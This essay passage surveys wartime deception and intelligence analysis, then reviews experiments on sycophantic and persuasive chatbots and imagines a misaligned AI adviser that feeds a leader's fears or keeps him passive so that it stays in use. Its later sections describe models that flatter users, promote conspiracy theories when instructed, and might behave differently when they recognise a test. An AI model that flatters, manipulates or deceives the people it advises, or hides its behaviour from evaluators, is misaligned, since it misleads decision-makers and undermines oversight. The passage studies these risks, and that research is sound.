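Israel had better evidence of Egypt's intentions than the offer. In *We Downplayed the Signs of Peace, Then Downplayed the Signs of War*, Alpher draws on his years in Israeli intelligence to describe secret talks in Morocco between Moshe Dayan, then Israel's foreign minister, and Egypt's deputy prime minister. It is unclear whether the officers who suspected a trick knew about these talks. The visit was also strong evidence, because it angered much of the Arab world, and a leader planning a war would be unlikely to alienate allies he might need.

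The mistaken suspicion did little harm because Israel's government let Sadat come while the army took precautions. It would have done far more harm if the government had refused the visit.

### Channels, missing evidence and a separate staff

R. V. Jones, who headed British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, argued that a fake is much easier to detect when the target examines it through several channels at once. Suppose a deceiver has an 80% chance of making any one channel agree with his story. With five independent channels, his chance of making them all agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

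Checking channels against each other works only if they are independent. Garbo, Brutus and Tate looked like three separate sources to Berlin, but MI5 controlled all of them. The target therefore needs to consider both how many channels agree and who could have tampered with each one.

Heuer also advised analysts to consider what evidence was missing. They should work out what they would expect to see if the enemy had a certain plan, how likely they would be to see it, and what its absence would imply. An army of 25 divisions should produce prisoners, photographs and stray radio messages as well as agents' reports. But a lack of such evidence means little if the target of the deception has no good way to collect it. In 1944 German aircraft could seldom photograph southern England, so a lack of photographs was poor evidence that the camps there were empty.

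Heuer's main proposal was to write down several explanations and judge each piece of evidence by how well it distinguishes between them. Experiments had shown that people are bad at thinking of all possible explanations, and an analyst can't choose one that never occurs to him.

In 1981 Heuer suggested a counterdeception staff to make the case for deception on questions too large for one analyst to argue both ways, such as whether the Soviet Union had systematically misled the United States about its missiles. Harris (1973), in *On Countering Strategic Deception*, had found nothing in public sources to confirm that the United States had any organised ability to detect foreign deception. Heuer reports Harris's later observation that American counterintelligence officers worked alongside the people who ran spies, while analysts had no equivalent.

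Heuer did not want the new staff to become an elite or an official devil's advocate. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, offers some support for his caution about devil's advocates. It cites academic studies in which they did not reliably make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred.

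### Competing hypotheses on 9 June 1944

Heuer (1999) devoted a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* to a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Row by row, he rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, and sets aside items that fit them all equally well. He then ranks the hypotheses by how much evidence counts against them, checks whether the ranking depends on one or two doubtful items, and lists future events that would change his mind.

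Three days after the Normandy landing, a German analyst could have used this method to compare three hypotheses about the army in southeast England:

- **Second landing:** The army is real and will soon make another large landing.
- **Reinforcement:** The army is real but will reinforce Normandy.
- **Invention:** Much of the army does not exist, and the British control the agents who report it.

The percentages below are illustrative guesses at how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis.

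| Evidence by 9 June | Second landing | Reinforcement | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Allies bombed the Seine bridges | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| None of the army's divisions had appeared in Normandy | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Agents predicted a second landing | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Dover and Folkestone had few extra landing craft in late May | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Garbo transmitted for two hours and nobody stopped him | 10% | 10% | 50% |

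The bombing is equally likely under all three hypotheses, so it does not help the analyst choose between them. The absent divisions and the agents' reports are evidence against reinforcement, but they fit an invented army and a second landing equally well. The landing craft are evidence against a second landing. Garbo's long transmission is the only item that favours an invented army over both alternatives.

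Suppose the analyst starts out 75% sure of a second landing, gives reinforcement a 20% chance and an invented army 5%, and treats the five items as independent. After the first three items, he is 90% sure of a second landing. The last two lower this to 57% and raise the chance of an invented army to 38%. If he had not considered that the army might be invented, the same five items would have left him 92% sure of a second landing.

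The method's own scoring gives a different answer. If the analyst treats any figure below 50% as inconsistent, two items count against a second landing, three against reinforcement and none against invention. He would therefore rank invention first, although a second landing is still more likely by Bayes' rule. The count leaves out how probable each hypothesis was at the start, and the Germans had good reasons to expect a landing near Calais.

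Probably no German analyst had all the evidence in the table. Foreign Armies West had counted the landing craft, while the Abwehr's officers in Madrid knew how long Garbo had been on the air. Those officers sent Berlin only a few sentences of his message, so the analysts there probably never learned how long it had taken to send, which was the most revealing fact about it. Revealing evidence is also much easier to choose now that we know the army was mostly invented.

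### Trials of the method

American and British intelligence agencies recommended the analysis of competing hypotheses to their analysts before there was much evidence that it worked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) describe the most relevant trial in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the method or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his language and whether he had a job.

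The method did not make the analysts more accurate. Nine of the 25 who used it (36%) picked the most probable tribe, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The method showed the same weakness as in the German example, since only 12% of those using it took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 52% of the others.

The method did change how analysts worked. Of those who used it, 80% considered which facts were most useful for telling the tribes apart, compared with 32% of the others. Those who used it were also much more likely to check how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions. But only five relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, as they had been taught to do. Most also counted the evidence in favour.

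Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used less reliable evidence, including informants' claims with reliability ratings. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether people's probabilities were consistent with one another and with how they had interpreted the evidence. People who used the method did no better than those who did not. They also tended to treat some evidence as favouring one hypothesis when it favoured neither.

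Earlier trials were more encouraging, but their results were mixed. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments with military analysts, published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced the tendency to favour an initial belief, but only among people without a professional intelligence background. This seems to be the experiment that Dhami and colleagues say had only 24 participants. They note that the experienced participants had shown less of this bias to begin with.

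These trials give agencies little reason to expect better forecasts from the method, but they are not good tests of whether it detects deception. In the tribe experiment, the captured man had supposedly taken a truth serum, so the analysts knew he was not lying. They also received all four hypotheses at the start, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method helps people think of a missing one. In the German example, the most useful step was adding the hypothesis that the army was invented. A better trial would plant false reports in some cases but not others, and count both the deceptions analysts missed and the honest reports they rejected.

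Training in Bayes' rule may be more promising. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives and then chose between them. At first, only 53% always chose the alternative they had rated more probable across eight problems. After brief training, 83% did. Training can therefore make analysts more consistent, but they could still believe a double agent.

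### Israel's review unit and 7 October 2023

Israel tried something close to Heuer's separate staff. According to Alpher, military intelligence set up a function to challenge accepted assessments after the surprise of 1973. The Mossad and the foreign ministry were to develop their own analysis, and prime ministers began to see raw reports as well as finished estimates. Alpher thinks these reforms were useful overall, but the Palestinian uprising that began in late 1987 still took Israeli intelligence completely by surprise.

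The review unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The findings of the Israeli army's inquiries, published in February 2025, describe a long-standing belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war. The army had expected, at worst, a ground attack at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes.

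Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion more than a year before the October 2023 attack, but officers thought it was beyond the group's abilities. Unlike the Belgians, who mistook captured German plans for fakes in 1940, the Israelis could accept that the plan was genuine and still treat it as an ambition. The night before the attack, Hamas fighters activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Senior officers discussed the signs but did not put the border forces on full alert.

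Hamas had also given Israel reasons to keep its belief. It stayed out of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Hamas would have done this if it wanted quiet, but also if it was saving its forces for a larger attack. So its restraint was weak evidence of its intentions, much like the absence of Patton's divisions from Normandy.

The attack shows that an army with a review unit can still be caught unprepared if it assumes it will receive a warning. It doesn't show that the unit was useless, because reviewers can only object, commanders decide whether to act, and the mistakes such a unit prevents are hard to count.

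### Kharkiv, September 2022

Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kharkiv region tested whether better surveillance makes surprise impossible. In the summer of 2022 Ukrainian leaders spoke openly about retaking the south, and Russia moved troops there to defend Kherson. Ukraine began attacking in the south on 29 August. On 6 September it also attacked near Balakliia in the northeast, where Russia's defences were thin, and within about a week recaptured Kupiansk and Izium.

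Russia had drones and reconnaissance satellites, yet its forces near Balakliia were not ready for the Ukrainian attack. This supports Heuer's doubts about relying on intelligence collection, although it is unclear whether Russian commanders failed to see the Ukrainian build-up or saw it and misjudged it. Better collection would help if they had missed the build-up, but not necessarily if they had misjudged it.

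The threat to Kherson was convincing partly because it was real, and Ukraine retook the city in November. The Soviet tank armies opposite Lvov posed a similarly real threat in 1944. A defender who dismisses such a threat as a bluff leaves himself open to a real attack, so he has to judge which offensive is more dangerous and when each will come.

Smaller deceptions have also worked under constant observation. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi, also in the Kharkiv region, in December 2024. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices where there were no soldiers. Ukraine then attacked elsewhere with uncrewed vehicles and captured part of a trench. The voices gave the Russians another source of information, but the Ukrainians controlled that source too.

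## Experiments on AI models that confirm or change beliefs

Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments in which people discuss a belief with an AI chatbot. Unlike historians studying wartime deceptions, these researchers can ask people what they believe beforehand and randomly assign the chatbot to agree or disagree. They can therefore test whether chatbots strengthen people's existing beliefs more easily than they weaken them.

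### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, some with one that questioned their views, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

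Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme, than in the control group. Agreement also made people 4.04 points more certain. The two shifts in extremity are small and nearly equal, so they are little evidence that confirming an opinion is easier than weakening it. The researchers asked for opinions just before and after the conversation, so these figures do not show how long the shifts lasted.

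The third experiment tested the effects of flattery and information separately. The agreeable and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on the extremity of people's opinions only when they supplied facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but selected facts accounted for most of the change in opinions. People also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although both were following instructions to take a side.

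A later study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), did not find that agreement made people more confident. It compared an objective chatbot, an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones on everyday tasks. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four chatbots. Talking a question through may have been enough to make people surer. Participants rated the objective chatbot lower for respect than the other three.

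### Flattery and trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable and immoral. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other version, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

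People also trusted the flattering version more. They rated its competence and integrity 8% to 9% higher, and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

The researchers asked for these ratings only after the conversation and had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the one-point gap could mean that flattery made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both. The critical version was also harsher than most human advisers, so people may have preferred the flattering version partly because they disliked being scolded.

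Two further experiments used written scenarios and found larger effects among 1,605 people. But these participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, so the chatbot was not confirming their own beliefs. The experiments are more useful as evidence that flattery can affect what people do. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

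In one of these experiments, participants who were told that a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI. Flattery influenced both groups to a similar degree, so trusting the AI less did not make people less susceptible to it.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best-known evidence against a simple version of Magruder's principle is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group that discussed something unrelated, and the effect was just as strong two months later.

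The model in that study argued for the truth, unlike a deceiver. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) therefore told models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. They recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments and asked them each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, average belief before the conversation was 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false.

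| Model | People | Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A share of 1,272 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | A share of 1,272 | 16.1 | 25.3 |
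| Grok 4 | A share of 1,272 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the rise and the fall in belief did not differ significantly, but very large changes were more common in the direction of the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, argued against the theories in 62.5% of the conversations in which the researchers had told it to argue for them, and average belief fell by 14 points.

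The instruction to use accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds but had little effect on the fall. The rise shrank partly because GPT-4o then refused to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations. When it did promote a theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. In each of the first three experiments, belief rose by 5 to 12 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Britain's double agents had also sent accurate details to support a false conclusion.

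These results do not show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them straight away. In the first experiment, belief fell 19 points after the correction and ended about 6 points below where it started. That agrees with the earlier evidence that a good debriefing removes most false impressions, but a deceiver's target would not get one.

The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. As in war, persuading people of a falsehood was easier than getting them to act on it. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. After a model argued against a theory, that proportion fell by 24 points.

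### A large trial of political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Each model tried to persuade people of a position the researchers had chosen, in conversations averaging nine minutes. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

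The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, one of the larger effects. A conversation with an earlier version was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. One month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy the researchers tried, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

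Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some models each person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. The British deceivers got similar information from Ultra. Yet no method of tailoring arguments to the individual added more than one point. The comparison is incomplete, because the models had to defend a fixed position, while the deceivers of 1943 could use what they learned to choose a story that suited Hitler's fears, such as a landing in Greece.

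### Whether the results fit Magruder's principle

The trials do not show that chatbots move people further towards their existing beliefs than away from them. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues test this most directly, and the shifts in the two directions were about equal. The 2024 study found that even committed believers could move a long way. The later conspiracy experiments started with people who were unsure, so they did not test the effect of confirming a firm belief. The main results in the British trial are averages over all participants, whatever they believed at the start.

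Even if a chatbot shifted everyone's beliefs equally, a deceiver would still gain by building on an existing belief, as in the earlier example of the confident and sceptical commanders. If the shift is 12 percentage points, a commander who is 80% sure of the false site becomes 92% sure, while a sceptic who is 10% sure becomes only 22% sure and still expects the attack elsewhere. Equal shifts are enough for Magruder's principle to hold, and the trials are consistent with it.

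Comparing shifts in percentage points may also understate how well confirmation works on people who are already fairly sure. Raising the commander's confidence from 80% to 92% means almost tripling the odds, from 4 to 1 to 11.5 to 1, while lowering it to 68% only means cutting them by about half. Confidence that is already at 95% cannot rise by 12 points.

The trials support the principle more clearly on trust. In the trials by Rathje and colleagues, people preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to use them. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the flattering model more. An adviser whom people consult again has more chances to influence them than one they dismiss after the first disagreement.

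But the conspiracy experiments also leave it unclear whether people always favour the adviser who takes their side, particularly when they are not committed to a side. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it. When Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments, excluding conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions, the models that argued against the theories received slightly better ratings.

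None of these trials followed people through months of advice from the same model. An agreeable model might move someone by two or three points in one conversation, but the trials don't show whether a hundred conversations would move them much further or the effect would soon level off.

### Officers advised by a machine

There are very few experiments on military officers or government officials who take advice from an AI, even though armed forces already use such systems. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to give senior commanders information about targets within minutes. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) calls the evidence on how militaries interact with AI limited.

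Their own experiment is one of the closest available. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

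The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as well tested, but that description made almost no difference to the civilians. Neither group was much more willing to follow an AI than a human. The cadets' training may explain the difference between the groups, but the researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets also did better in practice rounds.

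The experiment does not test Magruder's principle. When the advice agreed with what participants had already decided, it gave them no reason to change their answers. It might have made them more confident, but the experiment measured whether people switched, not how sure they were. Identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail is also much simpler than judging what an enemy government intends.

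Other research suggests that military users can trust automated systems too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more mistakes through over-reliance when an automated system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Garbo's accurate reports had a similar effect on his German controllers. In 1988, by contrast, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification, relied on their own judgement and shot the aircraft down.

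Some research on AI and war does not include a human decision-maker for the AI to advise. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for instance, studies how models reason as participants in simulated nuclear crises. Such work may help predict what a model would recommend, but not whether an official would believe it.

### Flattery by habit and deception for a purpose

In the persuasion trials, researchers chose what the models would argue. The results show how persuasive a deceptive model might be, but not whether a model would deceive anyone without being told to.

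Models flatter people without being told to. When Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also sided with the user in 51% of quarrels where an online community had judged the user to be wrong. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and users rate agreement highly, so this tendency can develop without any plan to mislead.

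A flattering model and a deceptive one may give the same answer to a user whose belief suits the deceiver. To tell them apart, a researcher could pose as two users with opposite beliefs and ask the model the same question. A model that flatters by habit would tend to agree with both users, while one with a goal would push both towards the same conclusion, as the models in the conspiracy experiments did when instructed. The test could miss a model that recognised it was being tested and changed its behaviour.

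The evidence on whether models deceive people to pursue their own aims was still inconclusive in late 2026. Anthropic (2026) argued in its *Risk Report* that its models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that people would very probably have noticed severe misalignment across many situations. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it added no new tests of the models. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

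## Where the comparison with an AI adviser holds and where it fails

Suppose a national leader relied on a misaligned AI for advice about a hostile nuclear power, and the AI fed his fear of that power. The AI would have some advantages that Britain's wartime deceivers lacked, but it would have to bring about a far more drastic decision than they ever did.

### What a close adviser would know

The British learned what Hitler believed partly from decrypts, which were often late and incomplete. In Norway, the Allies had to guess at his response from troop movements. An AI that answered a leader's questions every day would receive his views in his own words and his response immediately.

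This closeness also weakens one reason for building on existing beliefs. Heuer pointed out that a deceiver and his target have different worries and information, so the target may miss important clues and give weight to trivial ones. Planners who have worked on a message for a long time also tend to overestimate how clear it is. The resulting misunderstandings do little harm if the message agrees with what the target already thinks, but they can ruin an attempt to change his mind. An adviser that knew the leader well would cause fewer of them, so it would depend less on the leader's existing beliefs.

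An adviser could also influence what the leader reads. Daniel and colleagues compare Britain, where the deceivers controlled almost all the information reaching Germany, with the Mediterranean, where independent German agents kept reporting what they saw and heard. Deception there was harder and its results less predictable. A leader whose AI chose and summarised his reports could come to depend on it nearly as much as the Germans depended on their agents in Britain, even if every report he saw was true. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Marcus quotes a paper that describes sycophancy as "a bias in the selection of the data people see".

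The leader might not notice the flattery. According to United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket*, people in the Stanford experiments on personal quarrels rated the flattering and the critical chatbots as equally objective. Senior executives are especially at risk, according to an article in TechTarget, because their employees don't always voice concerns. The same is probably true of heads of government.

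How much these advantages matter depends on how much of the leader's information passes through the AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

### What the leader could learn elsewhere

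A head of government normally has sources that no single adviser controls, such as satellites, radar, diplomats and allied governments, and could use them to discover that an adviser had left something out. Hitler had very few such sources on southern England in 1944. But independent sources protect a leader only if he lets them change his mind, and Stalin dismissed good ones in 1941.

He would also hear from ministers, generals and perhaps other AI models, though the other models may be a weaker check than they seem. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, each in several versions, and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about a crisis or conflict, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across the models. All five answers agreed on only 43% of these questions. With so much ordinary variation, a leader could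 not tell from a disagreement between two models whether either was misleading him.

Agreement between models may not help much either, because they can share a tendency. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, models from three companies played the opposing leaders and sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw.

A leader in peacetime can also talk to his opponent, which Hitler could not usefully do in 1944. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* describes how Yuri Andropov met the American vice president and secretary of state in November 1982, the month he became Soviet leader. The following summer, Andropov told Averell Harriman that war might come through miscalculation. Conversations like these give a leader evidence that no adviser has filtered, although the opponent may lie, as Hitler did in his secret letters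 to Stalin, if those letters are authentic.

### Getting a leader to act

The most important difference between the wartime cases and the nuclear one is what the deceiver needs the target to do. In four of the five main cases, the deceiver wanted the target to keep doing what he was already doing. That requires no new order, and doubt can serve the deceiver almost as well as belief, because an unsure leader often waits. To use nuclear weapons, a leader must give an extraordinary order and other people must carry it out. If any of them has doubts, the order may fail.

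Some wartime deceptions did make the enemy act. After Mincemeat, Hitler sent an armoured division to Greece, but this was a small commitment that he could reverse. Daniel and colleagues describe a quicker example from 1943. As British bombers flew to the German rocket site at Peenemünde, the British convinced the German air defences that the target was Berlin, which drew the fighters away from the bombers.

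The most damaging example is from May 1940. The Germans convinced the Allies that the main attack on France would come through the Netherlands and Belgium. British and French forces massed in that direction while the main German force attacked far to the south, at Sedan, and then turned towards the Channel to encircle them. The Allies could not reverse their move in time. Even so, they were moving to meet an expected attack, as armies normally do. The deception influenced where they went, but it did not persuade a government at peace to start a war.

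A rough calculation shows how much more certainty a first nuclear strike requires than a precaution does. In the earlier example, calling up the reserves was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 1 in 20. Suppose a leader expects his country to suffer losses of 100 if the enemy strikes first. If he strikes first, he destroys some of the enemy's weapons but the rest hit his country, causing losses of 80, whether or not the enemy was planning to attack. If he waits, his country's expected losses are 100 times the chance that the enemy will strike, so striking first reduces them only if that chance is above 4 in 5. This calculation leaves out the people his own strike would kill.

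Suppose he puts the chance of an attack at 5%, then receives four reports, each of which he judges three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The first raises his estimate to 14%, the second to 32%, the third to 59% and the fourth to 81%. One report is enough to justify calling up the reserves. A strike could seem worthwhile only after all four, and even then only if he treats them as independent and hears nothing to contradict them. A leader whose fears were growing would therefore probably order precautions well before he considered a strike, which would give others time to object.

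But precautions can be dangerous too. The opponent may see an alert as preparation for an attack and respond with an alert of his own. Stalin worried about this in 1941. In *AI Arms and Influence*, threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. Two frightened governments could end up in a war that nobody had persuaded either to start. The difference between inaction and action is therefore more reassuring about a deliberate first strike than about alerts.

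Time pressure also makes the nuclear case more worrying. Daniel and colleagues cite psychologists who found that people rely most on their existing beliefs when they are relaxed or have too little time to weigh alternatives. With moderate tension and enough time, they look for information that might prove them wrong. A leader with minutes to respond to a reported missile attack would have little chance to do that.

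The deceptions of 1941 and 1973 also differ from the imagined AI case in that they soothed the target's fears. Fear usually made wartime leaders cautious or defensive. McClellan halted, Hitler kept troops in Norway and sent more to Greece, and Stalin held back from preparing for war because he was afraid of provoking it.

These cases therefore better support a different warning, that an adviser might keep a leader from responding to a real danger. The danger could be the AI itself. If a misaligned system needed to stay in use to achieve its aims, it would benefit from a leader who did nothing.

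### Operation RYAN

The nearest nuclear case, the Soviet programme RYAN, did not involve an enemy deceiver. The KGB, the Soviet security service, announced the programme to its senior officers in May 1981. It was meant to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike, and its name comes from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov, then head of the KGB, was its main supporter.

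*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German intelligence files to describe the programme. In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its London station to monitor signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the behaviour of church leaders and bankers. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators, including some about the White House parking lot.

Much of what is known about how officers carried out these orders comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. The Nuclear Museum quotes him recalling that his colleagues were sceptical of RYAN, but that none wanted to "lose face and credit" by contradicting headquarters. They sent alarming reports that they did not believe, and headquarters became alarmed and asked for more. These officers resembled a sycophantic model more than an enemy agent, because they supplied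 what their superiors seemed to want.

A list this long would have produced false alarms even if every officer had been candid. If each of the 292 indicators had a 2% chance of appearing in a given month for some innocent reason, an average of about six would appear every month when nobody was planning an attack. In October 1983, for example, American bases tightened security after a bombing in Beirut killed US Marines, and coded messages between London and Washington increased because of the American invasion of Grenada. Soviet intelligence regarded both changes as possible signs of a coming strike. Fischer found no evidence that the KGB had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights.

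No launch followed. Andropov does not seem to have thought an attack was imminent when the programme began. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to win without fighting.

### How dangerous 1983 was

Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November the KGB sent its stations a telegram reporting an alert at American bases. The telegram implied that one possible explanation was the start of a countdown to a first strike.

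Later findings support the view that the danger was serious. In 1990 a US presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, found Soviet evidence that concern about war had reached the General Staff and the Politburo, the country's top leadership. In 2021 the US government released intelligence suggesting that a Soviet air commander in Eastern Europe had ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2021) concluded from the newly released documents that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

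Miles, who worked in the archives of former Soviet allies, thinks the near miss is a myth. He argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. About a month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters. According to Miles, Soviet-bloc forces ended their alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use. A government that suspected a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. Nobody has found a copy of Gordievsky's telegram in the archives.

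Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, judged in a study for the CIA that genuine fear explained the Soviet alert better than propaganda did (Fischer, 1997). After later reading the East German files, he said he was one of the writers who had been too impressed by Gordievsky's documents. He still thought the fear was real, but described the Soviets as nervous and "not to the point of shaking in their boots".

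Much of this evidence is compatible, because Soviet leaders could fear a first strike in general without believing that this exercise concealed one. In March 1984 President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only making propaganda. The National Security Archive's answer is that they were doing both. Miles has a strong case that the Politburo was not about to order an attack. He has less evidence about what commanders in Poland and East Germany might have done after an accident or a misunderstanding, and he published in 2020, before the report about the air commander was released.

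RYAN shows that officials can feed their leaders' fears for years without causing a war, but a single case is only weak reassurance about AI. Even if such episodes had a 20% chance of ending in war, any one of them would still have an 80% chance of ending peacefully.

Soviet leaders also had other ways to judge the danger in 1983. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on the channels NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order. In September, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass missile launch, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The General Staff accepted his conclusion at once. If one AI had interpreted the spy's reports, the radio signals and the satellite data for everyone involved,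 these checks would have been much weaker.

### Whether an adviser could create a new fear

Magruder's principle suggests that a leader is most at risk where he already has a fear. The principle may understate the danger from AI, because a persuasive model might also create new fears. One participant in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues was 49% confident that the government was spreading "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour before a conversation with GPT-4o, 99% confident afterwards, and 10% confident after a correction. In the first experiment, the conversations also changed belief in conspiracy theories that the model had not discussed.

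Slowly creating a new expectation has wartime precedents. Daniel and colleagues describe how Germany increased its jamming of British coastal radar so gradually that the British, who had started with no mistaken belief about jamming, came to treat it as normal. In February 1942, two German warships passed through the English Channel undetected because the radar had become almost useless.

The wartime rule may therefore partly reflect the difficulties of deceiving someone from a distance. Deceivers often got slow feedback and competed with sources they did not control, so it made sense to choose a story the target would easily accept. An AI adviser in daily contact with a leader would face fewer of these difficulties.

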